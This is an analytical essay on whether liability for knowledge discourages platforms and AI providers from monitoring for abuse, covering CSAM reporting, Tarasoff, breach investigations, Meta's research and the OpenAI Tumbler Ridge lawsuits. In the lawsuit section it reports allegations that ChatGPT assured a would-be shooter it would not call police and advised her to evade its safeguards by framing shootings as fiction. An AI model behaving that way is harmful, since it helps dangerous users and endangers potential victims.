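The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, almost all of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 filed any reports that year, and five of those companies filed over 75% of the total.

The table gives each company's count for a full year or half year. Apple's count is from 2023, and the rest are from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own figures, in *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic (2026) respectively. Apple's figure comes from a complaint by the West Virginia Attorney General (2026), and the others come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

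| Company | Reports to NCMEC | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | 2025 |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | 2025 |
| Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million | 2025 |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | 2025 |
| Discord | nearly 490,000 | 2025 |
| xAI | over 135,000 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 126,597 | January–June 2026 |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | 2025 |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 15,079 | January–June 2026 |
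| Apple | 267 | 2023 |

AI developers are screening for child abuse images, and some have expanded their efforts. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which finds images that someone has already catalogued. A year later it was also running a classifier for new images, which led to 2,018 reports. xAI (2026) told the Senate that it had already filed over 127,000 reports in 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. A company that wanted to avoid knowing about these images would be unlikely to add a detector that creates another duty to report each time it correctly identifies one.

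However, the counts are a poor measure of how hard each company searches, because they also depend on how many users it has and what those users do. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image. Meta's count fell from 30.6 million in 2023 to about 11 million in 2025, partly because NCMEC began letting companies combine related reports and partly because Meta encrypted more of its messages. Figures for AI are especially hard to interpret because, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

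The REPORT Act is a better test because it extended the duty to report without adding a duty to search. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the year before the Act, and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The platforms may have searched more, or only started reporting what they were already finding. Either way, there is little sign that the new duty made platforms as a group avoid learning of trafficking, although a few companies could have done so without changing the total much.

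The duty did less to improve the quality of reports, because the statute leaves their contents largely to the provider. The police could not act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, since none identified a suspect or a location. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reported that Amazon was scanning data for training AI models, which it said came from outside sources. Amazon therefore often had no user to identify, which is a more innocent explanation than the deliberate ignorance its statement suggests.

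Amazon's staff later reviewed those reports and found that 99.6% were false positives, confirming only 4,376 as CSAM, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The law encourages mistaken reports to some extent, because a provider risks a fine if it knowingly withholds a report but risks very little if it files a mistaken one. NCMEC and the police have to deal with the mistakes.

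Some reports about real users were not much more useful. Police originally could not use more than 90% of xAI's because they contained too little information about the user, and only 4% of Grindr's included a location. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into the eight companies in the table other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple. By August, NCMEC reported improvements at all eight. Amazon had added human review, and xAI had refiled its old reports with fuller information, though NCMEC had pressed xAI on this before the inquiry. Public embarrassment seems to have affected the companies' record-keeping at least as much as the statute did.

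### Apple's decision not to scan

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. An employee would review an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could force Apple to search for other things, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced that users could choose to encrypt their iCloud photos so that Apple could not view them.

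In 2023 Apple filed 267 reports, while Google filed 1.47 million. West Virginia's complaint also quotes a 2020 text message in which an Apple manager called Apple the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". He reportedly added that the company had chosen not to know in enough places that it could not really say how much there was. So Apple's ignorance was at least partly deliberate. But the manager explained it by saying that Apple put privacy first, whereas Facebook put its effort into safety, and he did not mention liability.

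The timing also makes liability an unlikely explanation. Apple abandoned the plan after privacy advocates objected to it, and the reporting duty had not changed since the announcement. The law mattered mainly because it let Apple drop the plan without a penalty.

Encryption explains only part of the gap between Apple and the companies that report heavily. Engadget's *Apple accused of underreporting suspected CSAM on its platforms* noted that WhatsApp made nearly 1.4 million reports in 2023. WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, but it can check profile photos and the messages that recipients report. Apple holds the keys to iCloud photos unless the user has turned on extra encryption, so it could scan many of them on its own servers. The type of product probably matters more. On a social network, strangers see what a user posts and complain about it, and advertisers leave if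 the problem becomes widely known. Few people other than the owner see a private photo library, and Apple sells its phones partly on a promise of privacy.

Two victims, under the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple, arguing that iCloud was defective because it lacked any tool for detecting known images. Judge Noël Wise dismissed their proposed class action under Section 230 in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). According to Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, she accepted that Apple might have known in general how people used iCloud, but held that this did not affect its immunity. Apple had not broken its duty to report either, because it never identified the images.

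Wise had largely dismissed a separate iCloud suit in 2025, partly because the complaint did not adequately allege that Apple had actual knowledge of the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Defeats Suit Over Child Porn on iCloud System for Now* (2025). Not searching for the material therefore helped Apple somewhat in court, even if that was not why it stopped searching. West Virginia's own suit will stay in state court, according to Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026).

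Wise was unhappy with the result in Amy's case and wrote that if lawmakers want companies to act, "they must require it under the law". Goldman, a law professor, objects that she gave too little attention to the drawbacks. In his view, scanning private files makes them more vulnerable to hostile governments and other attackers, so privacy is a form of safety. Her suggestion also raises a Fourth Amendment problem, because a law that forced Apple to scan might prevent prosecutors from using what the company found.

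### Doe v. Twitter and the cost of reading a complaint

Twitter, unlike Apple, had looked at the material in the case against it. Judge Danielle Forrest's opinion in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025) takes the facts from the complaint. A trafficker posing as a classmate on Snapchat tricked two boys, one of them 13, into sending nude images, and blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter. One of the boys and his mother both reported it, and he sent identification to prove he was in it. About a week after his first report, Twitter told him it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. The posts drew more than 150,000 views. Twitter removed them and reported them to NCMEC nine days after the boy's first report, when the Department of Homeland Security intervened.

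The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Twitter from most of the claims, including those over leaving the video up and over search features that helped people find such material. Twitter's knowledge of what the video showed did not remove that protection. The boys had also sued under the sex-trafficking law that FOSTA exempts from Section 230, but the court held that leaving up known CSAM is not active participation in trafficking.

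The court allowed two claims to continue. In one, the boys argued that Twitter was negligent because it broke the federal duty to report promptly. Section 230 did not bar this claim because a provider can report a video to NCMEC without removing it or monitoring anyone. Forrest stressed that the boys did not claim Twitter had to search its platform, or even review the complaints it received. The duty began once Twitter had actual knowledge. The evidence of that knowledge was Twitter's own statement that it had reviewed the posts.

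Reading the complaint therefore exposed Twitter to this claim. Twitter would have been safer if the complaint had sat unopened in a queue, as long as nobody had deliberately left it there. A company that refused to open such a complaint could well be found willfully blind, since the boy had pointed to a particular video and proved who he was. The ruling also makes careless review riskier, because a reviewer who sees an abuse video and wrongly clears it may still have given the company actual knowledge.

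The second surviving claim works in the opposite direction. The boys alleged that Twitter had made CSAM too hard to report because users had to find a separate form and log in to an account, and could not use the form to report private messages. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because Twitter could fix this without monitoring content. If such claims succeed, a company that tried to avoid knowledge by hiding its complaints form would risk liability.

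The court decided only the question of immunity. Twitter can still argue that California law gives the boys no right to sue over a late report, and the boys may find it hard to prove how much of the harm came from the late report rather than from the video staying up. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the two claims are going ahead, according to *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which represents the boys.

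### Testing whether a model can make such images

Criminal law also makes it risky for AI developers to test whether their own models will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers usually test a safeguard by red teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce what it is supposed to refuse. If a tester gets a model to write malware, the company can study the file and delete it, but a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have committed a serious crime. Federal law bans knowingly producing or possessing such material, including computer-generated images that look like a real child, and has no general exception for safety research. A narrow defense to possession covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but a systematic test could easily produce more.

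The reporting duty lets a company protect itself by acting on what it finds, but the possession laws don't, because the crime may be complete as soon as a test produces an illegal image. A prosecutor seems unlikely to charge a careful developer, but the possible sentences are long and individual employees would be taking the risk.

Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model can produce both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but the test does not show whether the model's safeguards would stop a determined user. Researchers at Stanford also had to work indirectly in 2023, when they looked for CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of images for training AI models. They used matching tools and asked a Canadian child protection center to confirm the results, so that they did not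 have to hold the images.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a defense for authorized testers. The proposal would let ministers approve AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under set conditions. In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed a bill the same year to encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM, with some protection from liability for those that do. The bill would not clearly protect a tester who makes new images.

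eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* reported that OpenAI asked for broader protection in its April 2026 Child Safety Blueprint, written with input from NCMEC and the Attorney General Alliance. The blueprint proposes a safe harbor for companies that detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence or do safety research in good faith, but not for those that act negligently. This would cover small developers that a government might never get around to approving. But a company would learn whether its testing had been careful enough only after someone challenged it, whereas an approved British tester would know before starting.

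## Evidence from therapists, breach investigations and Meta's research

American psychotherapists have faced liability over dangerous patients since the 1970s, long enough to see whether they began to avoid learning which patients were dangerous. More recent evidence comes from companies that suffered data breaches and from Meta. Plaintiffs sought these companies' own reports and studies.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

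In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976) sets out her parents' allegations. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and stopped the attempt to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

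The court held that her parents could sue the therapists. A therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine", that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

"Should determine" is a form of constructive knowledge, so a therapist gains little by ignoring warning signs. But he can still avoid the duty by not treating the patient, and he can't be blamed for missing what the patient never tells anyone.

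Professional associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings, and that a therapist who used ordinary professional skill would not be liable merely for being wrong. Justice Mosk accepted the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He rejected the "should determine" half of the rule because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence. His version would have been fairer to therapists who made honest mistakes, but it would also have rewarded those who avoided judging whether a patient was dangerous.

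*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), which argues for a similar duty on AI companies, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it and four that do neither. Many of the mandatory laws are closer to Mosk's view than to the majority's. Arizona's statute, quoted in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), applies only if the patient has communicated an explicit threat of imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim. California adopted a narrower statute of this kind in 1985. These duties depend on what the therapist knows, so a therapist who steers the conversation away from violence may never trigger them.

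### Did the duty increase homicides?

The best-known study of the effects of therapists' duty to warn, economist Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014), found that mandatory duties raised homicide rates by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

The dissertation describes how he reached the figure. He used death certificates to calculate each state's homicide rate from 1981 to 2003, and classified its law each year as mandatory, discretionary or absent. He compared the change in a state's homicide rate after it adopted a duty with the change over the same period in states whose law stayed the same. He allowed for permanent differences between states, national changes in crime and a separate trend in each state, and controlled for unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and other factors that might affect homicide.

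Several checks support the result. The estimate was similar whether a court or a legislature had created the duty, which makes it less likely that legislators were reacting to rising crime. The estimate was about seven percentage points higher when Edwards left out killings by strangers, which fits a law about identifiable victims. The duties had no clear effect on car theft, larceny, robbery or manslaughter, and homicides did not start to rise before the laws changed.

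Edwards suggests that patients may hide violent thoughts or stay away from therapy, and that therapists may avoid the subject or turn away risky patients. He describes therapists as left in "liability-free ignorance". But he did not observe any therapy, and he says he cannot determine from his study which of these happened.

Discretionary laws showed no significant effect on homicides. These laws let therapists break confidentiality but don't make them liable for staying silent, so patients still have some reason to keep quiet. If only mandatory laws raised homicides, that would point toward therapists' fear of liability as the cause, but the estimates for discretionary laws are too imprecise to be strong evidence of this.

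The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Some of the extra killings could come from people the laws had kept out of treatment, but therapy would still have to be remarkably good at preventing murder for the effect to be this large.

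The timing is also a problem because sixteen states adopted clear mandatory duties between 1985 and 1991, while crack cocaine was driving up homicides in some places much more than in others. Edwards had no good measure of crack use, so he combined drug-related deaths in the earlier years with federal cocaine arrests from 1993 onward. California contributes no before-and-after comparison because its duty dates from 1976 and his data begin in 1981.

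The estimate also changed considerably between drafts. Behar (2010), *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, reposted the abstract of a January 2010 version, which put the increase at 9.5%. Economists have since become warier of this kind of comparison. When states adopt a law in different years, the calculation partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which distorts the result if the law's effect changes over time. Nobody seems to have published a replication that addresses this problem. The study is a reason to take the worry seriously, but it is weak evidence that therapists avoided knowledge and even weaker evidence that people died because they did.

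### What therapists said they did

Surveys give more direct evidence about therapists' behavior, and it points both ways. Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues mailed therapists a questionnaire in 1987 and analyzed the 872 replies in *Warning Third Parties* (1993). About 46% of respondents said they avoided potentially dangerous patients. Of those, 40% gave fear of Tarasoff liability as at least part of the reason, while others cited the difficulty of the work or fear for their own safety. So somewhat fewer than one in five respondents said they avoided such patients at least partly because of the law.

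But 37% said that the ruling had led them to discuss violence with patients more often, and 32% said they paid more attention to minor threats. In an earlier survey, published by Stanford's law review in 1978, about 27% of therapists said they now focused on dangerousness more often, while 16% said they avoided exploring it. This is roughly what a constructive-knowledge standard should produce. Once a therapist has accepted a patient, asking about violence carries less legal risk than missing what a competent colleague would have found, but refusing the patient carries even less.

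Most of the therapists do not seem to have known the law in detail. Only 30% were familiar with California's narrower statute, so many were probably still responding to the court's broader rule. They also seem to have overestimated their risk. Almost half were more afraid of lawsuits because of Tarasoff, yet only two of the 872 had been sued under it. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006 and only six verdicts for plaintiffs.

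Patients may have withheld more than therapists did. Sixty percent of the therapists thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information once they knew it might reach a third party. As Edwards points out, therapists who dislike the duty have a reason to exaggerate its harms. The therapists were also describing their patients' motives secondhand.

### Breach investigations without a written report

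When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how they got in and what they took. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, examined what happens to those findings. They interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers who manage breaches, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

None of the 23 lawyers surveyed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

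The lawyers said openly that they avoided written reports to keep them from plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Lawyers had hoped that these rules would cover forensic reports if they, rather than the company, hired the investigators. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it the report on its breach, and a similar ruling against the convenience-store chain Rutter's followed in 2021. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% did not afterward. Another explained that plaintiffs fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to be able to say that none exists.

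The companies with the worst security were the least likely to get a report, though they needed one most. Several lawyers said they would avoid a report if the investigation had found very poor security, but might ask for one if the company had been well protected and unlucky. They were particularly wary of written recommendations, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, victims of a later breach could use the other six to help prove negligence.

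This affected security as well as litigation. Investigators said that spoken advice is lost when employees leave, and that technical staff struggle to get money for improvements that aren't recommended in writing. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Many of the lawyers thought oral briefings or their own summaries were good enough, but investigators complained that lawyers often garbled the technical advice.

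Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. Their sample leaned toward specialists in breach response and included no in-house general counsel. Some interviewees also suspected that breach lawyers exaggerate the importance of confidentiality because it keeps them in charge of the investigation. Even so, the evidence on motive is unusually good, because the lawyers admitted to something that makes them look bad and investigators independently described the same practice.

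But these companies were avoiding records more than knowledge. A company with an intruder in its network has to investigate, even if its lawyers don't want a written record. Security tests before a breach are a better parallel to misuse monitoring, because a company can decide not to run them. Courts rarely treat those tests as privileged, so if the theory is right, companies should cut back on them. Most interviewees thought this risk was more theoretical than real, since preventing a breach is worth far more than keeping a bad test result out of court. A few lawyers worried that some clients were deterred from testing, and several tried to soften or suppress alarming assessments.

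Insurers could push companies back toward keeping records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A company making such a claim would then have a financial reason to write down what went wrong.

### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed many researchers to study how its products affected people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave journalists and Congress thousands of internal documents. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It summarized a survey of girls who already had such concerns, and Meta objected that press coverage had misrepresented the research. Critics nevertheless routinely cited the slide against the company.

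Facebook soon restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups on safety. According to documents that whistleblowers gave Congress in 2025, its lawyers also advised researchers to involve them in sensitive studies, so that legal privilege might apply, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. The whistleblowers, who had worked on virtual reality, also alleged that lawyers discouraged collecting data that showed young children were using the company's headsets. American privacy law imposes extra duties on a company that actually knows a user is under 13, so if the allegation is right, the lawyers were trying to keep the company from learning this as well as from recording it.

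Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the whistleblowers had combined a few examples into a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. That figure makes a general ban on research unlikely, but it doesn't show which questions the researchers were free to ask.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia ruled that privilege did not protect certain communications between Meta's lawyers and its researchers, because the lawyers had advised the researchers to block or change findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine legal advice and said that it had not deleted any findings. The ruling determined what evidence the District could use and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

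Another set of court filings, from lawsuits by school districts, described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs said Meta was burying evidence of harm. Meta said the method was flawed, because participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. That objection is reasonable, but Meta could have run a better study. Meta ended the project before Haugen's disclosures, so the decision can't have been a reaction to them. If Meta was trying to avoid knowledge of harm, it failed, because the plaintiffs obtained both the result and the record of its decision to stop.

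Plaintiffs used Meta's research against it at two trials in early 2026. Jurors in Los Angeles heard about an internal survey of teenagers and parents that found parental supervision did little to curb compulsive use. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. The next day, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. Nobody can tell how much the research influenced the jurors, but other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that plaintiffs used it.

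There is little public evidence that other companies have cut research as a result. Twitter and Google, like Meta, had already shrunk their safety teams in 2022 and 2023, but they did so while cutting jobs across the business. Such evidence would also be hard to find, because there are few records of studies that nobody commissioned. In one counterexample, OpenAI published an estimate in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

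### How closely these cases resemble an AI provider

The breach interviews are the strongest of the three bodies of evidence, because many people described the same practice and the lawyers responsible for it gave liability as their reason. The evidence on Meta ranks second. The documents are detailed, but they concern one company, which disputes what they mean, and much of the account comes from its opponents in court. The evidence on therapists covers far more people but is the weakest, because the survey results are mixed and the homicide estimate doesn't measure what therapists knew.

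Like an AI provider, a breached company has records that plaintiffs want, but it is also a victim of the attack and needs to know how it happened. Misuse of an AI system mostly harms outsiders, so the provider loses less by not looking for it. The provider also can't keep its findings oral, because automated scanning creates records. It can avoid having those records only by deleting them quickly or scanning less.

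Meta's studies were about harm that its own products might do to ordinary users. They were separate projects that the company could cancel without affecting its daily operations. An AI provider's research on emotional dependence, or on how often people ask for help with fraud, could be just as easy to drop. Misuse monitoring is harder to give up because the provider also uses it to enforce its rules and block attackers.

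Therapists are the least like AI providers. A therapist may see a hundred patients a year and can't avoid hearing what they say, while a provider has to build a system before it learns anything about a particular user. Therapists also have professional reasons to act. In the 1987 survey, 97.5% of respondents said they would warn a potential victim, or might depending on the circumstances, even without a legal duty. A provider can't interview its users before accepting them, so it has no close equivalent to turning away a dangerous patient. But it can raise its classifier's cutoff so that fewer conversations are flagged.

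The comparison with therapy may fit users better than providers. A user who learns that a chatbot company reports threats to the police can keep quiet, as some patients apparently did, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can see what they type.

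## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Families of people killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, want a California court to give OpenAI a duty like the one therapists have. OpenAI's system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack, and its staff had reviewed it. The families' lawsuits may therefore show whether monitoring accounts for misuse can leave a provider worse off in court.

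### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

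Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI told the police about the banned account only after the shooting. That spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

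*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's threshold for going to the police as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". By that standard, the decision not to report the shooter may have been correct, since an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent. But requiring imminence excludes dangerous people who are not yet ready to act. Banning them also makes it harder for the provider to notice when they become ready. After June, OpenAI could have seen the danger growing only through the second account, which it had not connected to her.

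### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI admits that it flagged, reviewed and banned the first account, decided not to report it, and failed to catch the second account. It maintains that what it saw in June 2025 did not meet its threshold for reporting, and it denies that it owed the victims a duty.

The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They also allege that the company's leaders overruled its safety staff. No court has tested either allegation, and it is not publicly established who made the final decision. O'Leary did not name anyone or mention any disagreement.

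If two reviewers did recommend a report, their recommendation would be the most damaging evidence that monitoring produced. It would suggest that people at OpenAI had concluded the user was dangerous, which is close to the first half of the Tarasoff test for therapists. A manager could still have had good reasons to disagree, since more than half of the people whom reviewers judged dangerous in the earlier calculation about violent users were harmless. But a jury would read the recommendation knowing that eight people had died. A provider that fears creating such evidence could tell its reviewers not to write down recommendations, much as lawyers handling data breaches tell investigators not to write reports.

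*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes less redacted versions of the complaints, which the court released on December 8. In spring 2025 Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed thinking about a mass-casualty attack but had not acted on the thoughts. It allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realized. In other exchanges she allegedly said that she had access to guns, asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly assured her that it would not call the police.

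The messages from spring 2025 came before the ban and describe fantasies without a definite plan, so reasonable reviewers could have disagreed about them. If the exchange about the mall also came before the ban and the reviewers saw it, OpenAI's statement that it found no credible planning looks much weaker. If it took place on the second account, perhaps nobody at OpenAI read it until after the shooting. At least one conversation in the complaints, about whether people would idolize a female mass shooter, took place six months before the attack, after OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account.

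### Forty-one lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed seven federal suits against OpenAI in April 2026, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, a decision he called inexcusable (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On September 21, the attorney general announced the province's own suit (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The local school district also sued, and by November there were 41 cases.

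OpenAI first argued that a court in British Columbia should hear the lawsuits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun regulation, and that the witnesses and records were there. The province weakened this argument a few days later by suing in California itself. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. If damages there are that low, the threat of liability would give a provider little reason either to monitor or to avoid monitoring.

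In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the chat logs. She allowed narrow redactions and held back the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal. CP24 also reported that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI's November motion to dismiss the cases was still pending.

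The order shows how a provider's records can become public, which is part of the downside of monitoring that Arlen identified. But most of these records are chat logs, which OpenAI would probably have had even if it had never scanned them, because ChatGPT normally saves conversations so that users can return to them. Monitoring added the flag, the reviewers' opinions and the decision to ban her.

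### Which claims depend on OpenAI having looked

The plaintiffs make four main kinds of claim. The table compares how strong each would be if OpenAI had run the same chatbot without scanning any conversations.

| Claim | Basis of the claim | Strength if OpenAI had scanned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | OpenAI did not tell the police about a user it had reviewed | Much weaker |
| Negligence | OpenAI dealt carelessly with a dangerous user and let her return | Weaker, unless reasonable care includes monitoring |
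| Defective product | ChatGPT responded to violent plans in dangerous ways | About the same |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI helped a user it knew to be dangerous | Almost certain to fail |

The product claim depends least on monitoring because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote, whether or not any employee read it. It may also matter more than the public debate about calling the police suggests. In her sealing order, Corley described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases. Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If that is true, improving the model's training would have helped more than adding reviewers.

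Monitoring records could still support a product claim. A history of flagged conversations about violence could help prove that OpenAI knew its model responded badly to them. But plaintiffs could also prove this with the chat logs and the company's own tests of the model.

The aiding claim requires that OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's plans while it was helping her. The ban makes this hard to prove, because OpenAI stopped serving the account its staff had reviewed and says it discovered the second one only after the attack. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if they could show that someone at the company had connected the two accounts earlier, or that OpenAI left the first account open for some time after reviewers understood the danger.

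One of ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar allegedly described her as no longer just thinking about violence and as arming herself. A plaintiff could argue that when a company's product generates such a sentence, the company knows what it describes. If a court agreed, providers could no longer protect themselves by not scanning messages, because their models process every message anyway. A court seems unlikely to agree, since courts usually look at what a company's people knew, and a model can produce an alarming sentence about a user who is writing a novel.

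### OpenAI's defenses

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a duty to act on its reviewers' warnings. He relied on Tarasoff and said ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI answered that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, as McIntyre reported.

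That would be a good answer to a claim under California's statute on psychotherapists. It is a weaker answer to the argument that the court should extend Tarasoff's reasoning to a new relationship, because the Tarasoff court was creating a duty that therapists had not clearly had before. OpenAI has a better argument that its relationship with users differs from a therapist's relationship with patients. A therapist knows the patient, has trained to assess danger and can see the patient again, while OpenAI's reviewers saw text from someone they had never met. Those differences may justify a less demanding duty, but they don't obviously justify having no duty once the reviewers have concluded that someone is dangerous.

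OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. This defense is relevant to the product claim, which would hold the company liable for what its model wrote. It is much weaker against the claim that employees should have called the police, because OpenAI could have reported Van Rootselaar without changing ChatGPT's responses to her.

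OpenAI can cite its internal threshold as evidence that it made a considered decision under an existing policy, but a company's policy does not determine what the law requires. If the court recognizes a duty of reasonable care, the plaintiffs can argue that the threshold was too high. If reviewers recommended a report even though the threshold was not met, the plaintiffs can also argue that it was too rigid.

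In the Florida State case, by contrast, the widow alleges that OpenAI never flagged the gunman's conversations, and the company has argued, according to Law360, that it could not have known what he planned. OpenAI cannot easily argue this about Van Rootselaar's first account. It denies any duty to warn in both cases, and if the courts agree, its monitoring will have made little difference to the outcome. But if each court recognizes a duty that depends on what the company actually knew, OpenAI could defeat the failure-to-warn claim in Florida but lose on it in California, even though its monitoring worked better in the California case.

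### Would OpenAI be safer if it had scanned nothing?

Knowledge-based liability for failure to warn probably discourages monitoring. If OpenAI had not scanned for misuse, there would have been no flag, review or recommendation for the company to ignore. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that OpenAI should have known about Van Rootselaar, which requires a duty to look for dangerous users. American courts have seldom imposed such a duty on online services.

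A company that scanned nothing would still face some risk of liability. OpenAI and other large providers already monitor for violence, so a plaintiff could argue that a careful company does the same. The company's argument that it could not have known about a user's plans would also be less convincing because it had chosen not to look. But a jury would hear these arguments only if the judge first decided that the company owed the victims a duty of care.

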